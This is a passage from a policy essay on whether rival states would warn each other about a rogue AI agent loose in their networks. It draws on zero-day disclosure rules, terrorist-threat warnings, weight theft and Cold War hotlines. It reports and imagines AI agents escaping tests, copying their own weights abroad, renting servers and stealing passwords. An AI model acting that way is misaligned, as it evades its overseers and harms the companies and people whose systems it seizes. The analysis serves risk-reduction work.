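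An escaped AI is usually harder to trace than fallout. The Swedes used wind patterns to trace fallout to the Soviet Union in a day, but Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. Bollinger and colleagues think monitoring public sources could give useful early warning of a loss of control, particularly through traces that an agent leaves in computer infrastructure. So far, outsiders have sometimes found such traces long afterwards. *Deviant Machines* reports that the research organisation Transluce used public records outside the developer's control to move the earliest known agent activity from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. A discovery after several months may embarrass a government, but it comes far too late to serve as a warning.

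A state has the most reason to admit an escape early when the agent has already broken into the rival's networks and left evidence of where it came from. If the agent were American, Washington would have good reason to write to Beijing before Chinese investigators reached their own conclusion. Washington would have the least reason to do so if the agent had been active only in the United States, because Beijing would be unlikely to find out, even though a warning at that stage would give Beijing the most time to prepare.

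## Would a state exploit its rival's exposure instead of warning?

A state would probably stay silent while a rogue AI was quietly collecting servers and passwords in its rival's networks, and would be much more likely to warn once the AI threatened to kill people. The United States has treated other secrets in roughly this way. It has told Russia and Iran about terrorist plots against their citizens, but it keeps some software flaws secret so it can hack foreign computers.

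Suppose the agent in the earlier example has rented its sixty servers in Guizhou but none in Ohio. It has also broken into a Chinese shipyard that builds warships. American intelligence officers notice the agent because they are already spying on the hosting company in Guizhou. The Chinese government knows nothing about it.

### What silence could yield

By watching, the officers would see how long Chinese defenders take to notice an intruder and which machines they protect first. If the agent ran on a Chinese model, the officers would also see what that model can do without supervision. The agent might also copy the shipyard's files to its rented servers, where the Americans could read them without breaking into the shipyard themselves.

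Intelligence services already exploit human hackers in this way. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, had taken over tools and servers belonging to an Iranian group and used them to spy on new victims. A rogue AI would probably be a less risky target than Iran's hackers, because no government would retaliate on its behalf.

American hackers could also enter the shipyard through the security hole the agent used. Chinese investigators might later blame the agent for everything they found. A backdoor could give the hackers access long after the agent had gone, which would be valuable in a war over Taiwan.

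Some officials might welcome the damage to a rival. The United States restricts chip exports partly to slow Chinese AI development, and an agent that used up a Chinese laboratory's computing power would have a similar effect.

### What silence risks

The main risk is that the agent won't stay in China. By the time it tried to rent servers in Texas, it might have more money, more stolen passwords and more copies of itself than when the officers first saw it. They could have helped Beijing remove it while it was still on sixty machines.

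Chinese investigators might also find the American hackers in the same systems as the agent and conclude that the United States had launched it. Even if the Americans had only watched the agent, Beijing might later learn that they had known about it for three weeks, and would then have little reason to warn Washington about future incidents.

Hackers can also lose their tools to a target by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016, a year before someone leaked them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after seeing the NSA use them in an attack. A capable AI agent might also copy tools that American hackers used on a machine it controlled.

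Officials could delay a warning for three days to get one more set of files and then decide again, without ever choosing permanent silence. Each delay might seem reasonable, but the agent could be harder to remove after each one.

### How Washington decides whether to keep a software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An American agency that finds one can tell the maker, or keep it secret and use it for hacking. In 2010 the government created a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) explains that some flaws were so dangerous that even the NSA's hackers wanted to disclose them.

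In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the journalist Kim Zetter describes how the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends one or the other. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies in the process, which include the CIA, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and they vote if they can't agree. If they choose disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If they choose secrecy, they reconsider a year later, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting the flaw.

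The government says it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. In the year to September 2023 it disclosed 39, including ten that it had decided to keep in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. If the 90 per cent figure held that year, the board considered about 43 flaws and kept about four, but the government hasn't published the number it kept. Some flaws also never reach the board because, as Zetter explains, agencies don't have to submit those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements.

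American hospitals and banks use much of the same software as Chinese ones, so the US government usually has to disclose a flaw to protect its own citizens. Even a 90 per cent disclosure rate would therefore not show that Washington wants to protect its rivals. Under the VEP's charter, the board must put the public's interest first unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. A flaw in a router sold only in China would put few Americans at risk, so the board would have little reason to disclose it. The agent in the shipyard also puts few Americans at risk as long as it stays in China, so Washington would have little reason to warn Beijing about it.

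The VEP offers a way to help China without sending Beijing a message. If the agent were getting into computers through an unknown flaw in Windows, Washington could tell Microsoft, which would send a patch to users in both countries. The patch would stop new break-ins through that flaw, but it wouldn't remove the agent from the shipyard or shut down its sixty servers.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

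The best-known flaw that the NSA kept was in Windows, and the agency exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported that the NSA used the tool for more than five years, and that some of its staff worried about what would happen if anyone else got it. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, infers that the NSA discovered the flaw after the VEP began in 2010. Even if it did, the procedure may have had little influence on the first decision to keep the flaw. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA itself was reviewing the flaws it held and not passing the decisions up to the National Security Council.

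A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the NSA's tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, reportedly because the NSA had told it about the flaw after learning of the theft. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). That evening a researcher found a way to switch it off.

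In England, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 34 per cent of National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to the British data regulator (ICO's *NHS cyber attack*). The health service was not a specific target. The ransomware also infected computers at Chinese universities, the Russian interior ministry and the American delivery company FedEx. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

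Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an interest in shifting attention to the NSA because the flaw was in its product. The criticism is still fair, because an earlier report would have given users years instead of two months to install the patch.

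American officers watching the agent in China would be taking a similar gamble, that they could benefit from a danger without it reaching their own country or its allies. They would have less control over the agent than the NSA had over EternalBlue, because the agent could leave by itself, while EternalBlue stayed where it was until somebody stole it.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rule also bars them from giving the details to foreigners other than the product's maker, according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021). The VEP covers flaws that the American government has found or acquired, but under the Chinese rule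 the state also learns of flaws that private companies have found.

Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended the company for six months from a partnership that shares information on cyber threats, because the company had not told the government promptly.

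American observers suspect that Chinese spies use the vulnerability reports. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, exploits flaws that people submit to the government. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* only infers that the ministry has access to them, because the government also encourages companies to send flaws to a database that the ministry oversees. A researcher interviewed by The World (2024) compared the system to making American companies report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database.

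If a Chinese company found a rogue AI using an unknown software flaw, it could therefore tell the software's maker, but it couldn't send the technical details to an at-risk hosting company in Ohio. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to warn the Americans, and its intelligence service might learn how to use the flaw before any warning went out.

### Would AI make secret flaws less useful?

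AI is making it harder to keep a software flaw secret for long. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI has measurably changed how fast people find and exploit flaws. According to the SANS Institute, a training organisation, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one of its models had found more than 500 serious flaws in free software. If several AI systems are searching the same code, a government that finds a flaw should expect someone else to find it soon. Keeping the flaw secret then benefits the government less and puts its own citizens at greater risk.

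The cryptographer Matthew Green expects a later effect that could encourage secrecy. If software companies use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them, governments will have fewer left to use (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). An agency with only a few ways into Chinese networks would be more reluctant to give one up. For a flaw that a rogue AI is already using, the first effect probably matters more, because at least one other party has found the flaw.

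A warning that describes a flaw could also help criminals exploit it. If details of the shipyard's security hole leaked from Beijing, criminals could quickly use it against American companies. The SANS Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 attackers take less than a day, on average, to exploit a flaw after its disclosure.

### The American duty to warn

The United States has a different rule for threats to people's lives. Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, applies when an agency has "credible and specific information indicating an impending threat of intentional killing", serious injury or kidnapping, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons*. The agency must warn the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them, which may mean warning a foreign government. It may stay silent if a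 warning would endanger its sources or methods. It also doesn't have to warn some people involved in drug dealing, violent crime or insurgency, according to emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015).

A separate federal law requires agencies to pass certain warnings to the FBI, but only about threats to Americans inside the United States, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*. The duty to warn Chinese or Russian civilians rests mainly on a directive that an administration could change. China has not published an equivalent.

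The United States has followed this policy even with governments it was trying to weaken. In December 2017, four months after Congress tightened sanctions on Russia, the CIA told Moscow that Islamic State supporters were planning to attack St Petersburg. The Russian security service arrested seven suspects. President Putin phoned President Trump to thank him and promised to pass on information about terrorist threats against the United States. He thanked Trump again in December 2019 for a tip about attacks planned for the New Year holiday.

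On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a memorial for Qassem Soleimani, a general whom the United States had killed four years earlier. Islamic State claimed responsibility. American officials later said that they had privately warned Tehran, early enough and in enough detail for it to prevent the attack or at least reduce the deaths. Militias that Iran supported were attacking American troops in Iraq and Syria at the time, so Washington had good reason to want trouble for the Iranian government.

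In March 2024 the United States warned Russia of a possible attack, although it was also arming Ukraine against Russia. On 7 March the American embassy in Moscow publicly advised people to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for the next 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately, reportedly naming Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, as a possible target. On 19 March Putin dismissed the public warnings as "outright blackmail". Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the venue. The head of Russia's security service said afterwards that the American information had been too general.

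These cases are good evidence that a government will sometimes help a bitter rival's citizens. But they include only the warnings that became public. If an American agency had decided to protect an informant and let an attack in Iran go ahead, probably nobody outside the government would know.

### Is a rogue AI more like a software flaw or a terrorist plot?

The table compares the three situations from the detecting state's point of view.

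| Feature | Secret software flaw | Terrorist plot in the rival's country | Rogue AI in the rival's networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Often the state that is keeping the secret | A group that both governments oppose | An AI that no government controls, as far as anyone knows |
| Victims | Anyone who uses the software | Civilians whom the attackers want to kill | At first, companies that lose money, passwords or computing power |
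| Spillover | High if both countries use the software | Low, apart from travellers | High if the AI can copy itself abroad |
| Cost to sources | The state loses a way into foreign computers | The rival may identify an informant or a tapped phone | The rival will search the network the state is spying on |
| Military value of silence | Often high | Almost none | High in a shipyard, low in a hospital |

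The main similarity between a rogue AI and a terrorist group is that both are third parties. When American officials warned Moscow about Islamic State, they weren't giving up an operation of their own, and they knew the group also wanted to kill Americans. Officials might see a rogue AI as a common enemy too, but only if they thought it would attack their country next.

The directive usually wouldn't cover a rogue AI's victims, because it applies to threats of intentional killing. An agent that has only rented servers and stolen ship designs doesn't meet that test. Even if it started shutting down hospital computers to use their processing power, lawyers could argue over whether it intended to kill the patients. Emptywheel asked in 2015 whether the duty covered cyberattacks, before anyone had to consider an attacker that might have no intentions in the ordinary sense.

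A state should be more likely to warn its rival when the danger could easily spread to itself, as with flaws in software that both countries use. The terrorism cases show that this risk isn't essential. Washington warned Iran about a bombing that posed almost no danger to the United States, partly because it had little to gain from staying silent. A shipyard's secrets could help the American military in a way that a massacre at a memorial would not.

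The need to protect intelligence sources is the biggest obstacle to a warning. Russian police could have acted on the Crocus warning by searching bags at the door of the concert hall, which would not have led them to the American source. Chinese defenders, however, would have to search the hosting company's machines to remove the agent, and they might find the American spying software there. Beijing could face the same problem. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denies any involvement. If the agencies are right and those hackers noticed a rogue AI in an American power company, a Chinese warning would prompt American defenders to search the network where the hackers were hiding.

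### What would tip the choice

While the agent is in the shipyard, it is much more like a software flaw. It is stealing from a military target, nobody is in danger of dying, and Washington would probably lose its access to the hosting company if it gave a warning. Given how the United States has handled software flaws, officials would likely keep watching instead of giving a warning.

Suppose the agent then breaks into a group of hospitals in Chengdu and disables the machines that control drug doses. The Americans would learn little from watching, and patients could die that night. This case is much closer to Kerman, and Washington would have a strong reason to warn Beijing even if the agent were unlikely to leave China. It might protect its source by describing only the hospital break-in and not mentioning the servers in Guizhou, but the agent would then keep running.

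The officers' choice could also change without any threat to life. If they saw the agent testing stolen passwords on an American bank, it would have become a danger to the United States too, like a flaw in Windows. If they learned that Chinese defenders had started searching the shipyard's network, they could expect to lose their access within days whether or not they warned China, so they would lose much less by warning.

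Much would also depend on who made the decision. The duty to warn requires an agency to send a warning unless it has a good reason not to, while under the VEP, agencies that want to use a flaw argue their case and then vote. The time limits for an ordinary disclosure add up to about 13 business days, but an AI agent might gather resources in hours. Neither procedure clearly covers a rogue AI in a Chinese network, and no published American rule establishes whether officials should warn or stay silent by default.

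## What if the rogue AI runs on stolen weights?

Stolen weights would make a warning harder to send. A state that stole a rival's model and then lost control of it would have to admit the theft to give a full warning. It could still send a useful partial warning that listed the agent's servers and wallets without saying where the model came from. The model's owner would also have a reason to hesitate, because asking a rival to shut down a copy could help the rival keep it.

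### Can AI companies protect their weights from a state?

AI developers probably can't yet stop a very capable state from stealing model weights if it makes the theft a priority. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and listed 38 ways to steal them, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It also defined five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND judged that nobody could achieve level 5 at the time. Some of its experts thought level 3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

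Security does not seem to have caught up since. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at about level 3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a standard part of twelve companies' policies, but a company with such a policy may still be unable to keep out a state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029, and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan these things years in advance. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach level 5.

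There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral that ended up online. Other reported breaches were less serious. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from staff messages, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. In April 2026 members of a private chat group got into Anthropic's Mythos model, partly through a contractor's access, but Fortune (2026) described people using the model, not copying its weights.

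The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged, so the owner may never notice, as SecurityWeek points out. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state hacking operations they knew about had never become public.

### Distillation is not weight theft

American accusations against Chinese AI companies mostly concern distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The new model has its own weights, and the original weights stay with their owner. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

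On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of words, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They said the companies had broken the American developers' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation can be a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

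China denied the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China had developed its AI through self-reliance.

If a distilled model went rogue, the company to contact would be the Chinese one that trained it, because an American developer couldn't match the model's files to its own and might never have tested it. Beijing would have no stolen file to admit to, but the accusation of distillation could still discourage a warning. A Chinese official who reported an escape from one of the six companies might expect the Americans to ask how the model got its abilities. The two governments would do better to discuss distillation before an escape than during one, and George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that they could take it up at later meetings.

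### Three situations involving copied weights

The table covers the case where the model is American and the copy is in China. The reverse could also happen, since the think tank CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal advanced AI if China develops it first.

| Situation | Who knows what | What a warning would admit | Who is best placed to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals an American model and loses control of it | Beijing knows about the theft and the escape. Washington may know about neither. | Beijing would admit to spying and to losing control of what it stole. | China can shut down the copies on its territory, but the American developer understands the model best. |
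| An American model copies itself to servers in China | The developer sees its weights leave. The Chinese host sees an intruder. Neither can be sure why. | Washington would admit the escape and reveal where Beijing could find the weights. | China, because it controls the servers. |
| An American developer learns that a stolen copy is misbehaving in China | Washington knows about the theft and how the model behaves. Beijing knows where it put the copy but may not have noticed the misbehaviour. | Washington would admit that it had failed to protect the weights, and reveal that it was watching the thief. | The Chinese laboratory running the copy, ideally with the developer's advice. |

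### China loses control of a stolen model

Suppose Chinese intelligence copies the weights of an unreleased American model and gives them to a laboratory in Beijing, which runs the model as an agent. The agent escapes and rents sixty servers in Guizhou and forty in Ohio.

If Beijing told Washington which model it was, American officials could ask the developer, which would know from its own tests how well the model hides and what kinds of software it can break into. The Chinese laboratory has none of those test records and may have had the weights for only a month. It therefore needs American help more than if it had lost control of a model it had trained itself.

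But the confession would also reveal that Chinese spies had got into the American company, which would then try to find out how. An employee who had helped them might go to prison. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Beijing would also have to expect retaliation against China.

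*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, describes such a theft. The safety team at OpenBrain, an invented American company, finds that its model Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it ever escaped. A month later, Chinese spies steal the model in under two hours by copying about 4 per cent of its weights from each of 25 servers. A monitoring AI detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little immediate damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

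In the story, Washington learns of the theft almost immediately. If the Chinese developer then lost control of Agent-2, Beijing could warn Washington without revealing the theft, although it would be warning a government that had just attacked the developer. If nobody had noticed the theft, the two governments would be on better terms, but Beijing would have to admit much more. An undetected theft is therefore probably more dangerous if the thief later loses control of the AI.

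### An American model copies itself to China

OpenAI could shut down the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 because it was running the models itself. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and hacked companies. But a developer couldn't switch off a stolen copy running on servers in another country.

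An experiment has shown that a small Qwen model can copy itself between continents. The largest models are harder to move. *AI 2027* puts its fictional Agent-2 model at about three terabytes, which would take 50 minutes to transfer at a gigabyte a second. RAND noted that the size of such models also makes unauthorised copying easier to spot.

Suppose the developer sees terabytes of its weights going to an address in Guizhou. Its staff would probably think China was stealing the model. Meanwhile, engineers in Guizhou might find an American AI breaking into Chinese networks and think the United States was attacking them. In the story *AI 2027*, the president orders cyberattacks after a suspicious transfer, and China is guilty. If the model had copied itself, the same order would punish China for a theft it hadn't committed.

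The two governments could look for signs of what had happened. A thief would probably move the weights to a secure data centre and keep quiet, while a rogue agent would have to find money and more servers. The address in Guizhou would prove very little. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers work through hijacked home and office devices, and that one such network infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide. An agent could hide in the same way. The best evidence would probably come from combining the developer's record of what the agent did before the transfer with the hosting company's record of who opened the account, which the governments could only do by talking to each other.

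Washington would have a good reason to hesitate, though, because its message would tell Beijing where to find a free copy of the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the weights can also reveal some of the techniques that the developer used to create them. Washington could ask Beijing to delete the copy but couldn't check whether it had.

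Silence would protect the weights only if Chinese engineers failed to find them. Once the agent has started breaking into Chinese networks, the engineers probably will find the weights, and Washington would then lose both the weights and the chance to explain how they got there. Washington should usually send the warning at that point. The choice is harder in the first few hours, when the copy is on a rented server and has not attacked anyone.

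Beijing could also be the first to understand what had happened. If it told Washington, it would be admitting that it had the weights, and American officials might not believe that the model had arrived by itself. If it said nothing and gave the weights to a Chinese laboratory, it would be stealing them, and the laboratory would be running a model that had already escaped once.

### An American developer finds its stolen model misbehaving in China

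An American developer might recognise its own model when a stolen copy attacks one of its customers. Or an informant in the Chinese laboratory might report that the copy had started opening accounts without permission. A warning from Washington based on that report would probably set off a search for the informant.

The developer's advice could help China get rid of the rogue copy, and it could also make the stolen model more useful. A list of the accounts the agent has opened would help only with the first. A way to retrain the model to stop looking for extra servers would help with both. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) explains that American companies usually offer their best models as a service, with built-in restrictions that block certain requests. A thief that runs the model privately has to build and maintain its own safeguards, and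 the developer's advice could save it months of work.

Washington could therefore send the list of accounts and keep the retraining method secret. That would be enough if the Chinese laboratory were willing to switch the model off. If the laboratory kept using the model, withholding the method would leave a badly controlled AI running in China, and the next escape might reach the United States. The United States faced a similar choice when it shared the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised launches, with the Soviet Union. The lock also made Soviet nuclear weapons safer to keep, but Washington thought sharing it was worthwhile. Helping the thief control a stolen model might be worthwhile too if the model could easily spread abroad.

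Beijing might suspect that a warning from Washington was a trick, because the owner of a stolen model would want the thief to stop using it even if it were safe. Washington could suggest that the Chinese laboratory test its copy by running it on machines with no outside connection, giving it a long task and watching whether it tried to reach other computers. A pass would not prove much, because a model can behave well in a test and badly afterwards, but a failure would give Chinese officials a reason to act without having to trust the Americans.

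### What if anyone can download the weights?

China now leads in models with published weights, according to ORF Middle East. If a rogue agent were running on one of them, no one would have to admit a theft. US officials could name the model in their first message without embarrassing the United States or accusing China of anything. Chinese officials could download the same model and check what the Americans had told them about it.

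If the rogue AI ran on publicly released weights, there would be no single owner to call. Alibaba could explain how it trained a Qwen model, but it couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers, and it might know little about a version that someone else had retrained. RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies once a model is public, and deleting one rogue copy would not stop somebody from starting another. A warning would have to focus on the agent's servers, accounts and money, and on whoever had started it.

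A government that had lost control of a stolen model might also try to hide the theft by saying that the agent was running on published weights. Investigators could disprove this if they captured a server with the agent's weights on it and compared the files with the published version.

### Can a state warn without confessing to theft?

A state can warn without admitting the theft if it sends traces of the agent and leaves out where the weights came from. In the example of the stolen model that escapes in Beijing, Chinese officials could send the address of the agent's wallet, the names on its accounts and a list of its forty servers in Ohio. The American hosting company could shut those servers down without knowing who had trained the model.

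Such traces don't necessarily reveal which model was used. In July, Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Beijing would have to be careful with file signatures, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. The signature of an unaltered weights file would immediately identify the model to its developer, though the signature of a program the agent used to steal passwords would not.

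The earlier model of the decision shows why a partial warning might be worth sending when a full one is not. Beijing is now the sender, and the harm is in the United States. As before, the numbers are only illustrative. H is 200, s is 0.5, w is 0.1 and R is 3, and Beijing could gain 5 units by exploiting the trouble there.

| Beijing's message | q | C | Value of warning | Cost of warning | Decision |
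|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and a confession | 0.4 | 40 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 200 + 3 = 35 | 40 + 5 = 45 | Stay silent |
| Traces only | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 200 + 3 = 19 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Warn |

The partial warning averts only half as much harm in the United States, but Beijing would be willing to send it. It might still lead the Americans to discover the theft, which would raise Beijing's disclosure cost from 5 to 40. Beijing should accept that risk if the message raises the chance of discovery by less than about 26 percentage points. The message may add little risk in this example, because the agent already has servers in Ohio. If its weights are on those servers, American investigators could find the weights whether or not Beijing sends the warning.

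Leaving out where the weights came from would also delay the response, because American officials would not know to phone the developer. If the hosting company's staff shut down the forty servers after the agent had moved elsewhere, Beijing would have to decide again whether to confess.

Chinese officials might be tempted to claim not to know where the model came from, which would be much riskier than not mentioning its origin. If the Americans later identified the weights, they would have caught Beijing in a lie as well as a theft, and would have good reason to doubt its next warning. Silence about the origin would look less suspicious if the two governments agreed in advance not to ask where a model came from until they had contained it. American prosecutors could still bring charges afterwards, so this rule would make confessing only slightly less risky.

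Beijing could also have a private Chinese security firm publish the wallet address and file signatures as an ordinary finding about a new hacking campaign. The government would admit nothing, but staff at a hosting company in Ohio might take days to read the announcement, or never see it.

Sharing only traces of the agent would not solve Washington's problem if an American model had copied itself to a server in Guizhou. Washington could send the server's address without saying whose model was on it, but Chinese engineers who went to remove the agent would find the weights.

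## What do Cold War hotlines and incident agreements show?

Cold War agreements show that bitter rivals can exchange routine notices for decades, but they are much weaker evidence that a government will report its own accident. Five agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed between 1963 and 1988 set out how each would contact the other. Such arrangements, often all called "hotlines", can serve three functions: letting leaders talk during a crisis, giving routine notice of planned actions such as missile tests, and warning a rival that something has gone wrong. A message about rogue AI activity would usually be the third kind, and only the 1971 agreement was mainly about such warnings.

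| Agreement | What a government had to report | Through whom | How fast | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing | Heads of government | No deadline for sending, but prompt delivery on arrival | Talking in a crisis |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | Unexplained nuclear incidents and unidentified objects on warning systems, if they could lead to nuclear war | Mainly the hotline | Immediately | Warning of an accident |
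| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and incidents between the two navies | Public notices to sailors and pilots, and naval attachés | Usually three to five days ahead for planned activities | Routine notice |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Whatever other agreements required | A centre in each capital | Depended on the other agreement | Routine notice |
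| Missile launch notifications (1988) | Every launch of a strategic ballistic missile | The risk reduction centres | At least 24 hours ahead | Routine notice |

### The hotline of 1963

The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct line between American and Soviet leaders in 1958, according to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017). Negotiations stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war while communicating by ordinary telegram. The Soviet ambassador recalled giving messages to a telegraph company's runner and praying that he wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl, according to Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024).

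Eight months after the crisis, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send any messages. American negotiators had argued that it was unnecessary, and perhaps unwise, to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. They chose typed messages over telephone calls because leaders on the phone might lose their tempers or misunderstand a translation.

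Leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. They had not used it during the more than three weeks in which the danger of war grew. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on the day the fighting began, and he and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days.

One exchange was similar to a warning. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and American aircraft set off towards it. Johnson explained this to Kosygin, in case Soviet commanders mistook the flight for an attack. Kosygin, who hadn't heard about the ship, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. A government might want to send a similar message if its efforts to stop a rogue AI could look like an attack on its rival. But Johnson's message was easy to send, because it admitted no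 fault and gave away no important secret.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", if Washington failed to make Israel observe a ceasefire. The Americans replied calmly, and the fighting soon ended. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because it was faster than the leaders' other sources of information. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out how the Americans would react if Moscow intervened, but he met his American contact too late to make a difference.

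The line was also much faster than the governments using it. On 6 June, Soviet leaders had apparently agreed on a message by 3 a.m. but didn't send it until more than ten hours later. The 18-hour timetable for an AI warning gives political leaders twelve hours to decide on a message and send it, which may be optimistic given that delay.

Johnson also complained over the hotline about Soviet press reports that American aircraft were fighting for Israel. The Soviet leaders asked their own ships in the Mediterranean, learned that the reports were false, and dropped the charge from the Soviet media. But they never told Johnson what they had found, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge. Washington could likewise conclude that Beijing had ignored an AI warning when Chinese officials had acted on it, and might then decide that the next warning wasn't worth sending.

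### The duty to report a nuclear accident

Eight years after agreeing to set up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to use it. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that a malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised action could conceivably have started a nuclear war.

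Article 2 requires each country to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon is involved must try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires immediate notice if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if either could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, article 5 allows either country to inform the other or ask for information.

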